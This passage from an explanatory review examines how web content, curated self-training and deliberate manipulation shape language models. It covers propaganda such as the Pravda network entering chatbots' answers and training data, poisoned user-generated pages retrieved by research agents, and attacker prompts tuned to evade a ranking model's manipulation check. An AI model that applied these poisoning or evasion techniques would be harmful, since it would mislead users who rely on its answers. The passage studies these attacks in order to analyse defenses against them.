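Suppose people are three times as likely to pick one kind of output as any other, and the first model produces it 10% of the time. Each round triples its odds, so its share rises to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and then 96%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of R keeps rising until the model produces only the outputs people like best among those the first model could produce. This holds for any K of two or more, although one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K.

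They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, by rewarding pictures that a classifier recognized as airplanes. Within ten rounds, the generator had collapsed to airplanes. They also tried rewarding the classifier's confidence in any class, without meaning to favor particular ones. The mix of classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than for others.

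Including real pictures in the training data limited the drift. When selected output made up a third of the data, the classes stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the models can move only a limited distance from the real data if selected output makes up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of pictures people choose among. With four pictures, that means less than a quarter.

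### Selectors who want something else

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction φ of the people choosing be malicious. They have in mind a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Let M be the manipulators' counterpart of R. For very large K, their formula for the next model implies that the average of R changes in one round by

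(1 − φ) × Var(R) / (average R) + φ × Cov(R, M) / (average M)

The first term comes from ordinary users and is positive as long as they like some outputs more than others. The covariance in the second term is positive if the manipulators tend to pick outputs that ordinary users also like, and the true reward then keeps rising despite the manipulation. If the covariance is negative, the reward may still rise if the first term is larger, but it may also fall or oscillate.

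A manipulator who always picks answers that name its headphones does little harm if those answers also tend to be helpful. The covariance is negative when it picks answers that hide a fault. Suppose that ordinary users prefer answers that mention the fault by odds of 2 to 1, that manipulators always pick one that hides it, and that everyone chooses from a large number of answers. By the same formula, the share of answers that hide the fault settles at 2φ, so if a fifth of the people are manipulators, 40% of the answers end up hiding it. This is more than the manipulators' own share because ordinary users sometimes pick these answers too. If ordinary users preferred the honest answers by only 3 to 2, 60% of the answers would hide the fault.

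In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Wei and Zhang gave users a fixed order of preference, with airplanes first and trucks last. The generator drew 50,000 pictures in each round, and 25,000 of them went into the next training set. With honest selection, airplanes made up a growing share of the pictures. Wei and Zhang then reversed 20% of the users' comparisons between pairs of pictures, using an algorithm to pick the most damaging reversals, and the generator ended up drawing mostly the least popular classes. When they reversed a random 20% instead, it still drew a reasonable number of airplanes and cars. Manipulators therefore need enough people, and they also need to know what users like and which choices matter most.

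After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 with the targeted attacks. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so a single round of attack mostly cancelled the improvement. The reward fell steadily only when the attack continued.

Adding real pictures moved the class proportions back towards those of the real collection, but not towards what users preferred. This is a success if the developer wants a model that reflects honest sources. On the web, however, the developer would first have to separate the manipulated pages from the rest, whereas Wei and Zhang knew which pictures were real.

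### From choosing images to publishing pages

Nobody published a web page in these experiments, so they apply to the web only by analogy. Similar selection happens on the web, where people publish some of a model's answers and discard others, answer engines choose pages to cite, and quality filters choose pages for training. But selection compounds only if the chosen items produce the next round's items. This always happens when a generator trains only on its own selected output, but on the web, many authors write without copying previously selected pages, and pages that aren't selected can stay online.

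We can calculate how much this matters using the earlier example of a filter that lets adapted pages through at twice the rate of other pages. Suppose that 5% of the pages people write are adapted, and that a model writes the pages people don't write, with the same proportion of adapted pages as its last training set.

| Share of pages that the model writes | Adapted share of the training set after many rounds |
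|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% |
| 24% | 13% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 77% |

If the model wrote every page, adapted pages would take over completely, as the airplanes did. If it wrote 24% of pages, Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the share with AI-written text, repeated selection would add only a few points to the effect of one round of filtering. The real effect is probably smaller, since many of those pages are human texts that a model only polished. But authors who copy whatever engines cite have the same effect as the model in this calculation, because they also turn one round's winners into the next round's pages.

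The analogy also treats manipulators as voters. Each person in Wei and Zhang's model makes one choice at a time, so the manipulators' influence depends on how many of them there are. But a web author can publish thousands of pages, and on an obscure subject one author's pages can outnumber everyone else's.

Results for one model may not carry over to several. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes two models that train on each other's output as well as their own. More human selection consistently improves a single model's match with users' preferences, but it can worsen the match when there are two models, because a change in the first alters the second, whose output then returns to the first. Malicious selection could have effects that are just as hard to predict.

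### A small push in every round

Manipulators can also gain without any selection if they build on the current model's output. The following is a calculation from the mixture model, not a result that anyone has tested. Suppose that stable text mentions a brand with probability p*. The rest of each training set, a share λ, comes from manipulators who copy the current model's text but raise the probability of a mention by d. Then

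p(t+1) = (1 − λ)p* + λ(p(t) + d)

and the probability approaches

p* + λd / (1 − λ)

The table starts with a model that matches the stable text, with p* at 10% and d at 5 percentage points.

| Round | Probability of a mention, λ = 0.25 | Probability of a mention, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 14% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 23.4% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 27.9% |
| Limit | 11.7% | 30% |

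In every round, the manipulators add a push of the same size to a model that has already learned part of the earlier pushes. Here λ determines the models' limit as well as affecting how quickly they reach it, whereas it affected only the speed with persistent spam, which doesn't depend on the model.

The advantage outlasts the campaign but gradually fades. If the manipulators stop but people go on publishing the model's text, each round multiplies the excess by λ. The excess takes about ten rounds to fall to a tenth of its size if λ is 0.8, while two rounds remove 94% of it if λ is 0.25. Keeping old text would slow both the rise and the decline.

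These figures assume that manipulators produce all the model-written text. If they produced only a tenth of it, the gain would be a tenth as large, so the limit at λ = 0.8 would be 12%. A small headphone maker that uses a model to write most of the pages about itself could come closer to the full effect.

### Readers whose tastes follow the model

Both mechanisms assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead studies people who gradually come to like what the model shows them. They select outputs, the model retrains on the selection, and their preferences then move a small step towards the new model's average output.

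If all the training data is selected output, every item has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and people like it best. Which equilibrium the system reaches depends on where it starts. In a CIFAR-10 simulation where people initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Their proof covers only an item that already makes up more than three quarters of the output, so the evidence for the rise from 10% is only experimental.

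Real data weakened the lock-in. When 90% of the pictures were real, the classes stayed nearly equal in size, no matter which class people preferred at first. When half were real and people initially preferred airplanes, four other classes fell from about 10% each to between 5.9% and 7.7% after 20 rounds.

Wei and colleagues also prove that with enough real data, the system has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. But the proof requires far more real data than the experiment used. The selected output must make up less than 0.3% of the training data when people choose fairly loosely, and less than one part in ten billion when they choose as sharply as in the experiment. The theorem therefore does not explain the stability they observed at 10%.

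The paper does not include manipulators, but it suggests how they could keep an advantage. Suppose a manipulator gets a type of page into many answers, and readers come to expect that type. Ordinary readers would then choose what the manipulator wants, so in Wei and Zhang's terms, the covariance could change from negative to positive. Readers would not be better off if the pages still hid a fault.

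This is more plausible for style than for facts. Shoppers may get used to confident buying guides with a single winner, but they will still notice when a battery runs out early. The study simulated preferences, so it does not measure how quickly real readers adapt.

### What works against a lasting advantage

Puerto and colleagues found that an author's gain from an edit shrinks as rivals copy it. In the calculation with repeated pushes, suppose that four headphone brands each get 25% of the mentions. Two makers then push their own brands up by 5 points each, taking those points from the other two. With λ at 0.8, the two pushed brands end up with 45% each and the others with 5% each. If the other two makers start pushing equally hard, all four brands return to 25%. Copying therefore removes the advantage only if the honest makers also manipulate, and a maker who refuses stays behind.

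Manipulators may also interfere with one another. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* proves that, under certain conditions, selection by people with different preferences leads to a stable mixture instead of a single winner. The earlier example also reached a stable mixture, in which answers that mentioned the fault kept 60% of the total while a fifth of the selectors worked against them.

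Developers can also filter propaganda out of their training data. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) built a language model covering 34 European languages. They excluded websites covered by European Union sanctions on Russian state media, as well as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of sites. They then sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topics and deleted those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. This makes it harder for propaganda to persist from one model to the next, but it must also remove honest pages on the same subjects.

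Another protection is that the most linked sites contain less AI-written text, so they feed less of a model's own output back into training. But a site with little AI-written text can still be manipulated, and some central sites let anyone contribute. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, asked three open research agents 176 questions. User-written pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia made up 17% to 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved, and the same few pages kept coming up for different questions on a topic. A manipulator who alters one of these pages can therefore affect many answers, though a moderator can undo the damage by correcting that page. After an early version of the study appeared, several online communities reported that they had been targeted by manipulators and had changed their moderation.

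Manipulators can also reach central sites through other people's citations. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used Pravda sites as sources. Developers often weight Wikipedia heavily in training, so the network's claims can enter the training data even if developers block the Pravda sites.

### The Pravda network in chatbots' answers

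The Pravda network is the best-known test of whether manipulation works on the real web. Its sites republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in many languages, and Bergmanis and colleagues cite a count of over 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. NewsGuard argued that the network was writing for chatbots rather than people, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming".

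Press coverage did not clearly distinguish two ways the Pravda network could influence chatbots, through their training data and through the pages they retrieve in searches. Meduza (2025) ran a headline about training data but quoted a NewsGuard passage about "retrieved data". A chatbot that finds a Pravda article in a search and repeats it may have learned nothing from the network in training.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's account. They collected 416 answers by repeatedly putting 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support a false claim. But about a third of the other 30 presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports",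 which could still lend it credibility.

All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched stories on Pravda sites, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, and that there is little evidence of grooming. They also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for not publishing all its questions or its coding rules, and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The published breakdown has a separate category for debunked claims, but without the coding rules outsiders cannot check how NewsGuard sorted the answers.

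The two explanations are compatible, because a manipulator can fill a data void on purpose. Lawfare describes how a false story can saturate fringe outlets until AI systems that summarize the web repeat it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some data voids may be artificial. They expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations across all types of question, but the theory in earlier sections predicts that a manipulator will have the most influence where few others write. Their results are still good evidence that a person asking about a well-known subject was unlikely to encounter the network, at least in April 2025, though this evidence rests on only three questions.

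Newer tests found higher rates, but they used different questions. In July 2026, the think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. According to *Дослідження* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, about one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. One answer, from a Mistral model, affirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and cited the foundation as its source.

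GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) tested models on topics chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers.

| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33.5% |
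| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Ten narrow claims and three widely debunked ones | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organization | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |

The differences probably come more from the questions than from the dates, so the table does not show that chatbots are getting worse. The GDI result does show that current models are still vulnerable where reliable coverage is missing. It is weaker evidence of entrenchment, which requires manipulators to do better than honest pages of equal merit, because many of these topics may have no honest page to compare. None of these tests put the same questions to successive models, which researchers would need to do to find out whether the advantage lasts.

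### The Pravda network in training data

The network's pages have reached Common Crawl, the archive from which many developers take their training text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted 37 pages from the network's English-language site in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, which makes them easy to copy. DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl's software had also come to rate the site as more valuable. If links from other sites contributed to that higher rating, a manipulator's success in one round would help get its pages into the next training set, but DFRLab did not test that explanation.

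DFRLab estimates that each snapshot of the archive contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one snapshot, they would make up only about 0.002% of it. DFRLab still considers it almost certain that the pages will skew future models on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that a model learned from the pages.

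DFRLab looked for traces of propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. The model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the researchers used older propaganda. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had copied at least 17 times in 2023. But it reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Articles from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, left no trace because their pages loaded the text with a script that the crawler does not run, so the archived copies were empty. Press releases on Glassbridge sites needed no script, and the model reproduced one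 from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word.

Getting pages into the archive is therefore not enough to influence a model, and the number of pages is a poor guide to what a model learns. A model may also be able to complete the RT article and still reject its claims when a user asks about them.

DFRLab calls successful manipulation a permanent compromise because only retraining can remove what a model has learned, but developers retrain routinely. If later training sets leave out the propaganda and the old model's repetitions of it, the new model has no source for it. The danger lasts longer if the network keeps publishing. Its articles then act like persistent spam, and their long-run effect on the models depends on their share of the fresh text.

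The strongest evidence that a publisher can shape models through training comes from state media in China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared CulturaX, a public training set, with text the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%.

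Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, on additional state-coordinated text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. This training came last, so the same documents might have less effect if a developer mixed them into a full training set. In commercial models, human raters found the Chinese answer to a political question more favorable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. State-coordinated text in the training data could explain this difference, but Chinese and English text also differ in many other ways.

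The Chinese government controlled its media long before language models existed, so most of this text was probably not written to influence them. Its effect comes from steady publication and from limits on what others can publish. The Pravda network can also publish steadily, but it can't limit what others publish, so its influence on a subject should shrink when independent writers cover that subject.

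## Which interventions the theory supports

An intervention can help the loop settle or improve the result it settles on, and many do only one of these. In the battery example, successive models settle on 30 hours without intervention, but the headphones last only 20, so settling faster would not help a shopper. Developers can change what goes into training, and operators of answer engines can change what authors gain by adapting a page.

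### A supply of independent text

Text that does not depend on the deployed model is the stable signal in Hardt's analysis, where even a small constant share of it eventually corrects the first model's errors. It can also reduce a bias that comes from the authors. Suppose the developer in the battery example adds laboratory measurements, which always give 20 hours, as a share s of the data. Since the pages average 15 + 0.5θ when the model's figure is θ, the next model gives

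(1 − s)(15 + 0.5θ) + 20s

and the figure settles at (15 + 5s)/(0.5 + 0.5s). That is 30 hours with no measurements, 26.7 if they make up a fifth of the data, and 23.3 if they make up half. The models also settle faster, because each round leaves 40% of the remaining distance instead of 50% when s is a fifth.

Training on independent text is one of the few measures that help with both problems, but only if that text is honest. Persistent spam is also independent of the model, and when selection is malicious, real data restores only the proportions found in the real collection. The evidence for language models comes from small experiments, such as the earlier one with Wikipedia text. The main drawback is that somebody has to keep producing the text. This is hard to justify for obscure products, since a laboratory would have to test, for example, headphones that few people ask about.

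### Filtering by origin

Deleting AI-written text lowers the model-written share λ. If 24% of pages are AI-written and a developer deletes those flagged by a detector with Open Pangram's error rates, the share falls to about 8.5%, but the developer also loses 4.5% of the human pages.

The benefit depends on how manipulators produce their text. When they keep adding a small push to the model's own text and λ is 0.8, the same filter would lower λ to 0.54. In the earlier example, this would cut their eventual gain from 20 percentage points to about 6. But if people write the spam themselves, the detector passes it as readily as honest human pages, so the models converge to the same biased result.

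The filter can even make the result worse. Suppose a fifth of the fresh pages are human-written spam and half of the honest authors had a model polish their text. If the detector flagged polished pages 72% of the time, spam would make up 28% of the remaining pages.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) screens whole batches of documents so that errors on single documents average out. Its score measures how far a batch departs from text written before language models were common. The score combines vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small models' estimates of the text's predictability differ. A simple cutoff produced four times as many false alarms as intended, but better calibration largely fixed this.

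Their results give little reason to delete text on this basis. In a small fine-tuning test, the AI-written text did not measurably reduce accuracy, so the filter had no loss to recover. Deleting more than the AI-written share risked harm. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it, so it does not cover the manipulators who matter most here.

### Penalties on large predictions

Hardt's penalty on large predictions, a form of regularization, makes retraining converge under feedback of any strength if the penalty is large enough. It is easy to apply because it needs no new data, but the developer can't use it to find the right answer. In the battery example, a penalty of δ moves the stable figure to 15/(0.5 + δ). A penalty of 0.25 gives the true figure of 20 hours and a penalty of 0.5 gives 15, but the pages contain no evidence of which is right.

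Developers of language models more often penalize large parameters than large predictions, so standard practice doesn't carry the same guarantee of convergence.

### How often to retrain

Changing how often a developer retrains can change who adapts to whom. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, explain this with a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers can study it and write emails that get past it. The designer then moves first and should choose a filter with that response in mind. But if the designer retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers' success depends on the next filter. They should therefore choose emails that lead the designer to a filter they find acceptable, which means the spammers move first.

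Letting the other side move first can benefit everyone. In one example, the designer fits a linear rule that predicts an outcome from a feature, and people can raise that feature by up to 2 units to get a higher score. The numbers below are for a true effect of 1 and no random error.

| | Designer moves first | People move first |
|---|---|---|
| Amount by which people raise the feature | 2 | 1 |
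| Increase in their score | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Designer's loss | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When people move first, they hold back because the more they inflate the feature, the less weight the designer gives it. If they raised it by more than 1 unit, they would lose more from the lower weight than they would gain from the higher value. If they could raise it by at most 1 unit, it would make no difference who moved first.

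The linear example overstates the problem, because its rule has no constant term. With one, the designer could subtract an increase that is the same for everyone. In a second example, only people who don't deserve acceptance change their features, so a constant can't cancel the change. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides still do at least as well when people move first as when the designer does. In simulations, this order was strictly better for both when undeserving people were common and could change their features a lot.

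The result is harder to apply to web authors because the theory treats them as a group that chooses one joint action. A single headphone maker has little reason to hold back, since its page barely changes the next model. The benefit would require authors to coordinate, or a few of them to dominate a subject.

Some parts of an answer engine also update faster than others, relative to authors. A spam filter may update faster than authors edit, but a language model that takes months to replace does not, so its developer moves first. To take advantage of this, the developer would have to deploy slightly different models, wait for authors to respond to each, and compare the losses. Zrnic and colleagues prove that this method approaches the optimum if the loss after authors respond is convex. But by their bound, halving the average excess loss takes 16 times as many deployments, and the excess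 also grows with the number of parameters. The method might therefore work for a ranking rule with a few adjustable weights, but not for a whole language model.

Ordinary retraining involves no such comparisons. Retraining more often reaches the same stable point sooner if feedback is weak, and makes errors grow sooner if feedback is too strong.

### Less weight on what is easy to fake

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a search engine that sees only a signal x of a website's quality. The signal is

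x = η + mβγ

where η is the site's true quality, γ is its owner's ability or willingness to manipulate, m is how easy manipulation is in general, and β is the weight the engine gives the signal. A higher weight leads owners to manipulate more. Since they do so to different degrees, the signal then tells the engine less about quality.

The table covers a case where m is 1 and quality and the ability to manipulate vary equally and independently. The errors follow from the paper's formula, assuming the engine corrects for the average amount of manipulation.

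| Rule | Weight on the signal | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 1 |
| Fit to data from before any manipulation | 1 | 1 |
| Stable point | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Optimal point | 0.59 | 0.29 |

An engine that starts at a weight of 1 and keeps retraining moves to weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and converges to 0.68. Lowering the weight slightly from there barely worsens the fit to the current data, but owners respond by manipulating less, which makes the signal more informative. For small reductions, the gain from a more informative signal is larger than the loss of fit, so the optimal weight is lower than the stable one.

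The developer has to resist retraining to keep this gain. Once the weight is 0.59, ordinary retraining on the new data would raise it to 0.74. Competition makes resisting harder, because an engine that gives a signal less weight than the data support ranks current pages slightly worse than its rivals do. Frankel and Kartik note that a government might therefore have to intervene, or competitors might have to agree on a lower weight.

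The adjustment is fairly small when quality and manipulation are unrelated. The optimal weight is always at least about 79% of the stable one, however easy manipulation is. The gain can be much larger if the owners of the worst sites manipulate most. In an extreme case, the optimal rule is almost perfect while the stable rule is almost useless. The theory has not been tested on web pages, although Frankel and Kartik mention a field experiment by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) that supports a method for choosing such rules.

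An engine following this advice would give a page's date less weight than the data support, because an author can change the date in seconds. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* supports going further and relying on features that cause quality. If random variation stays within limits, this gives the lowest possible error once people have adapted enough, but those features are hard to find.

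### Higher cutoffs and random ones

An engine can also respond to manipulation by raising the score required for a citation, but this harms authors who already deserved one. In the earlier example, pages that started at 70 or more deserved a citation, a citation was worth $2,000, and each extra point cost $100.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden as the average effort that deserving people need to be accepted. They prove that any fixed rule that is more accurate after manipulation than the original cutoff must impose a higher burden. The developer can choose a cutoff between the original and the most accurate one, but can't avoid the trade-off.

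A rule that involves chance can avoid some of it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) proposes raising the probability of acceptance gradually, so that no one gains by changing a feature. In the citation example, the probability could rise by 5 percentage points per point of score, from 0% at a score of 60 to 100% at 80. An extra point would then be worth $100 on average, which is what it costs. The table assumes that original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

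| Rule | Pages wrongly cited or left out | Average spending by deserving authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 70 | 20% | $0 |
| Cutoff at 80 | 10% | $167 |
| Cutoff at 90 | 0% | $667 |
| Probability rises from 60 to 80 | 5% | $0 |

Under the random rule, deserving authors don't need to edit their pages, but those with scores between 70 and 80 miss a citation a quarter of the time on average.

As in the previous model, the engine has to commit to its rule. If nobody edits, the engine could cite exactly the right pages by going back to a cutoff of 70, but authors would then start editing again. Braverman and Garg prove that the engine has this incentive to switch whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. Competition between engines also makes editing more profitable. If five engines used the rule above and a citation in each was worth $2,000, an extra point would be worth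 $500, enough to make editing worthwhile again.

One proposal is to limit the information the engine receives, which may be easier to enforce than a promise to ignore it. If the engine receives only a noisy version of the score, web authors can't be sure that a small edit will help, even when the engine uses a fixed cutoff. In one example, noise makes the engine more accurate than any fixed rule could be without it. The analysis covers only a single feature and includes no test on real data.

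Both approaches depend on what editing costs. Podimata notes that most of this research assumes the designer knows people's costs. If language models cut the price of a point from $100 to $20, the probability would have to rise over the whole 100-point scale to discourage edits. A higher cutoff would fail too, since authors could afford to add 100 points. The engine would need a feature that is harder to fake.

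Costs also differ between authors. An honest maker that pays $200 per point can afford only ten points, so if the cutoff is 90 and its page started between 70 and 80, it loses its citation. Milli and colleagues show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups and that the gap grows as the institution becomes more accurate. They illustrate this with credit score data.

### Changing the contest between authors

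A more even attribution rule makes authors more likely to settle, but it often made answers less relevant in simulations by Dekel and colleagues. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2024) keeps the rule that the best page wins and has the platform add its own pages instead.

In their game, each author divides a page of fixed length among several questions, and the page that gives a question the most space wins it. Suppose two headphone sites compete over flights, running, phone calls and gaming. One gives half its page to each of two questions, and the other does the same with the remaining two. Because neither site covers the other's questions, either could keep its own two with a brief mention of each and use the freed space to win a third. The other would then do the same, and the editing would never stop.

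Now the platform adds fixed pages that devote slightly more than a quarter of a page to each question. A token mention no longer wins a question. A site needs just over half its page to keep its two questions, which leaves too little to take a third, so neither site changes its page. The platform needs two added pages here, and in general it never needs more than one per author, however many questions there are. The added pages never win, because the platform breaks ties in favor of the authors. This arrangement also maximizes coverage of the worst-covered question.

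Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz prove that authors who keep making their best available edit reach this arrangement under certain conditions, one of which is that an author with several equally good edits picks the one that harms others least. Using different minimums for different questions can require fewer added pages, but then editing may go on forever.

The platform could announce a minimum score instead of publishing text, which would have the same effect without adding more model-written pages to the next crawl. But the theorem only covers how authors divide a page. It treats an invented battery life the same as a measured one, so the minimum score would secure stability without making pages more truthful.

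### Paying authors who share

Paying creators could encourage them to keep producing independent text. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform that hosts creators' work and runs an AI system that draws on what they share. The AI system competes with the creators for attention, but the platform pays them a fraction ρ of its AI revenue, divided in proportion to the quality of what each shares.

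A creator gains by sharing if ρ is higher than

own quality / (own quality + others' quality + α × others' shared quality)

where α measures how efficiently the AI system uses shared work. The strongest creators have the highest threshold, because their work would strengthen a competitor the most.

Suppose three creators have qualities of 6, 3 and 1, and α is 1. If nobody shares, their thresholds are 60%, 30% and 10%. A platform that pays out 45% attracts the two weaker creators. Once they share, the strongest creator's threshold falls to 43%, so it shares too. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this cascade to a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison fits this example because, if total attention and quality stay the same, the three creators together end up with 72.5% of the revenue, whereas they would have kept all of it if none had shared.

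If the platform used all their work without paying, they would get only 50%. Payment therefore helps authors whose work a developer would take anyway, but it may leave them worse off than if they could all withhold their work. The creators also need a real choice, which web authors don't have if crawlers ignore their requests to stay away.

The model assumes that the platform can measure quality. If the platform paid for citations or volume instead, manipulators would have another reason to produce pages. Keinan and Ben-Porat ran only synthetic experiments. Their algorithm searches for the payment that maximizes the platform's revenue, which may differ from the payment that keeps the most independent authors publishing.

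### A warning in the prompt

Answer engines can also prompt the model to look for manipulation. Bagga and colleagues extended their ranking models' prompt with an instruction to rank manipulative descriptions lower and list any questionable products. They then tried fourteen kinds of manipulation, including hidden instructions, invented reviews and fake awards, on 200 product listings and five models.

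The attacks that the models flagged most often also tended to do worst in the ranking. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most attacks, while DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini let more of them move up.

They also tested whether an attacker could learn to avoid the clause. They started from four prompts, one of which was not meant to be manipulative, and had a model revise each prompt six times to raise the listings' ranking without getting them flagged. Averaged across the prompts and ranking models, the share of flagged listings fell by 60 percentage points, while the listings rose by 2.2 places. With GPT-5 doing the ranking, a prompt that asked for extreme superlatives at first had every listing flagged and lost 4.14 places. By the end, fewer than 8% of its listings were flagged and it gained 0.52 places.

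The three manipulative prompts all came to include instructions for careful, factual prose without exaggeration, which suggests that the attacker had not simply learned to hide. Bagga and colleagues conclude that the remaining gains came from better content. That is plausible for overt manipulation, but a model given only the listing can't distinguish a believable false battery life from a true one or detect that a maker has left out a fault. Wen and colleagues found that misleading rewrites could be very effective against ranking models.

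The main results compare attacks with one another rather than the same attack with and without the clause, so it is unclear how much the clause contributed. The clause is still easy to add, and Bagga and colleagues present it as a minimal defense that developers should improve on. The test does not show whether the clause would help competing sellers settle.

### Google's spam policy

A penalty for manipulation changes web authors' incentives more directly. In May 2026, Google made clear that its spam policies cover attempts to influence AI answers (Search Engine Journal, 2026). According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the old definition of spam covered techniques for deceiving users or getting content to rank highly, and the new one adds attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A site that breaks the rules may rank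 lower or disappear from the results after an automated check or a human review.

Suppose a manipulative edit costs $1,000 and brings in $2,000, and a penalty would cost the site $50,000 in lost traffic. The edit then pays only if the chance of a penalty is below 2%. An established manufacturer has that much to lose, but a manipulator with a disposable website doesn't. A penalty can also spare honest authors a higher cutoff, provided Google rarely mistakes them for manipulators.

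The policy on mass-produced pages fits the theory better than filtering pages by origin does. It covers unoriginal content with little value "no matter how it's created", and Rijo (2026) confirms in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* that this includes pages written by people as well as by AI.

There are some signs of enforcement since May. Google released what it called "a normal spam update" on June 24 (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). Another followed on August 18, and GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) links it to mass-produced pages, AI content and thin affiliate sites. In October, *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that some search consultants had recently seen more penalties from human reviewers.

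The most specific figures concern companies that publish a list of the best products in their field and rank themselves first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes an analysis by the search consultant Lily Ray, which found that citations of such lists in Google's AI Overviews fell by 38%. Of the AI answers that did use the lists, 83% left out the company that had ranked itself first.

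These figures don't show that the new wording caused the decline. Search Engine Roundtable reported that many self-promotional lists lost their places in search results during Google's January updates, months before the policy changed. Google may have changed its ranking for other reasons, and there is no comparison group of similar pages that the policy didn't cover.

Enforcement also has legal and practical limits. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) concerns outside content placed on a trusted site to exploit its reputation. From August 30, after discussions with the European Commission, Google no longer applied the policy's penalties to results shown in the European Economic Area. It may instead rank the affected section separately from the rest of the site. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research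 on how hard it is to stop manipulation at its source. A manipulator who posts on a forum, for example, has no site of their own for Google to penalize.

The policy covers Google Search, including its AI answers. It doesn't stop a page from influencing other companies' engines or entering their training data.

### Popular proposals with little support

Some proposals, such as keeping secret how an engine chooses its sources, address the wrong part of the loop. Braverman and Garg reject secrecy as impractical because information leaks out over time.

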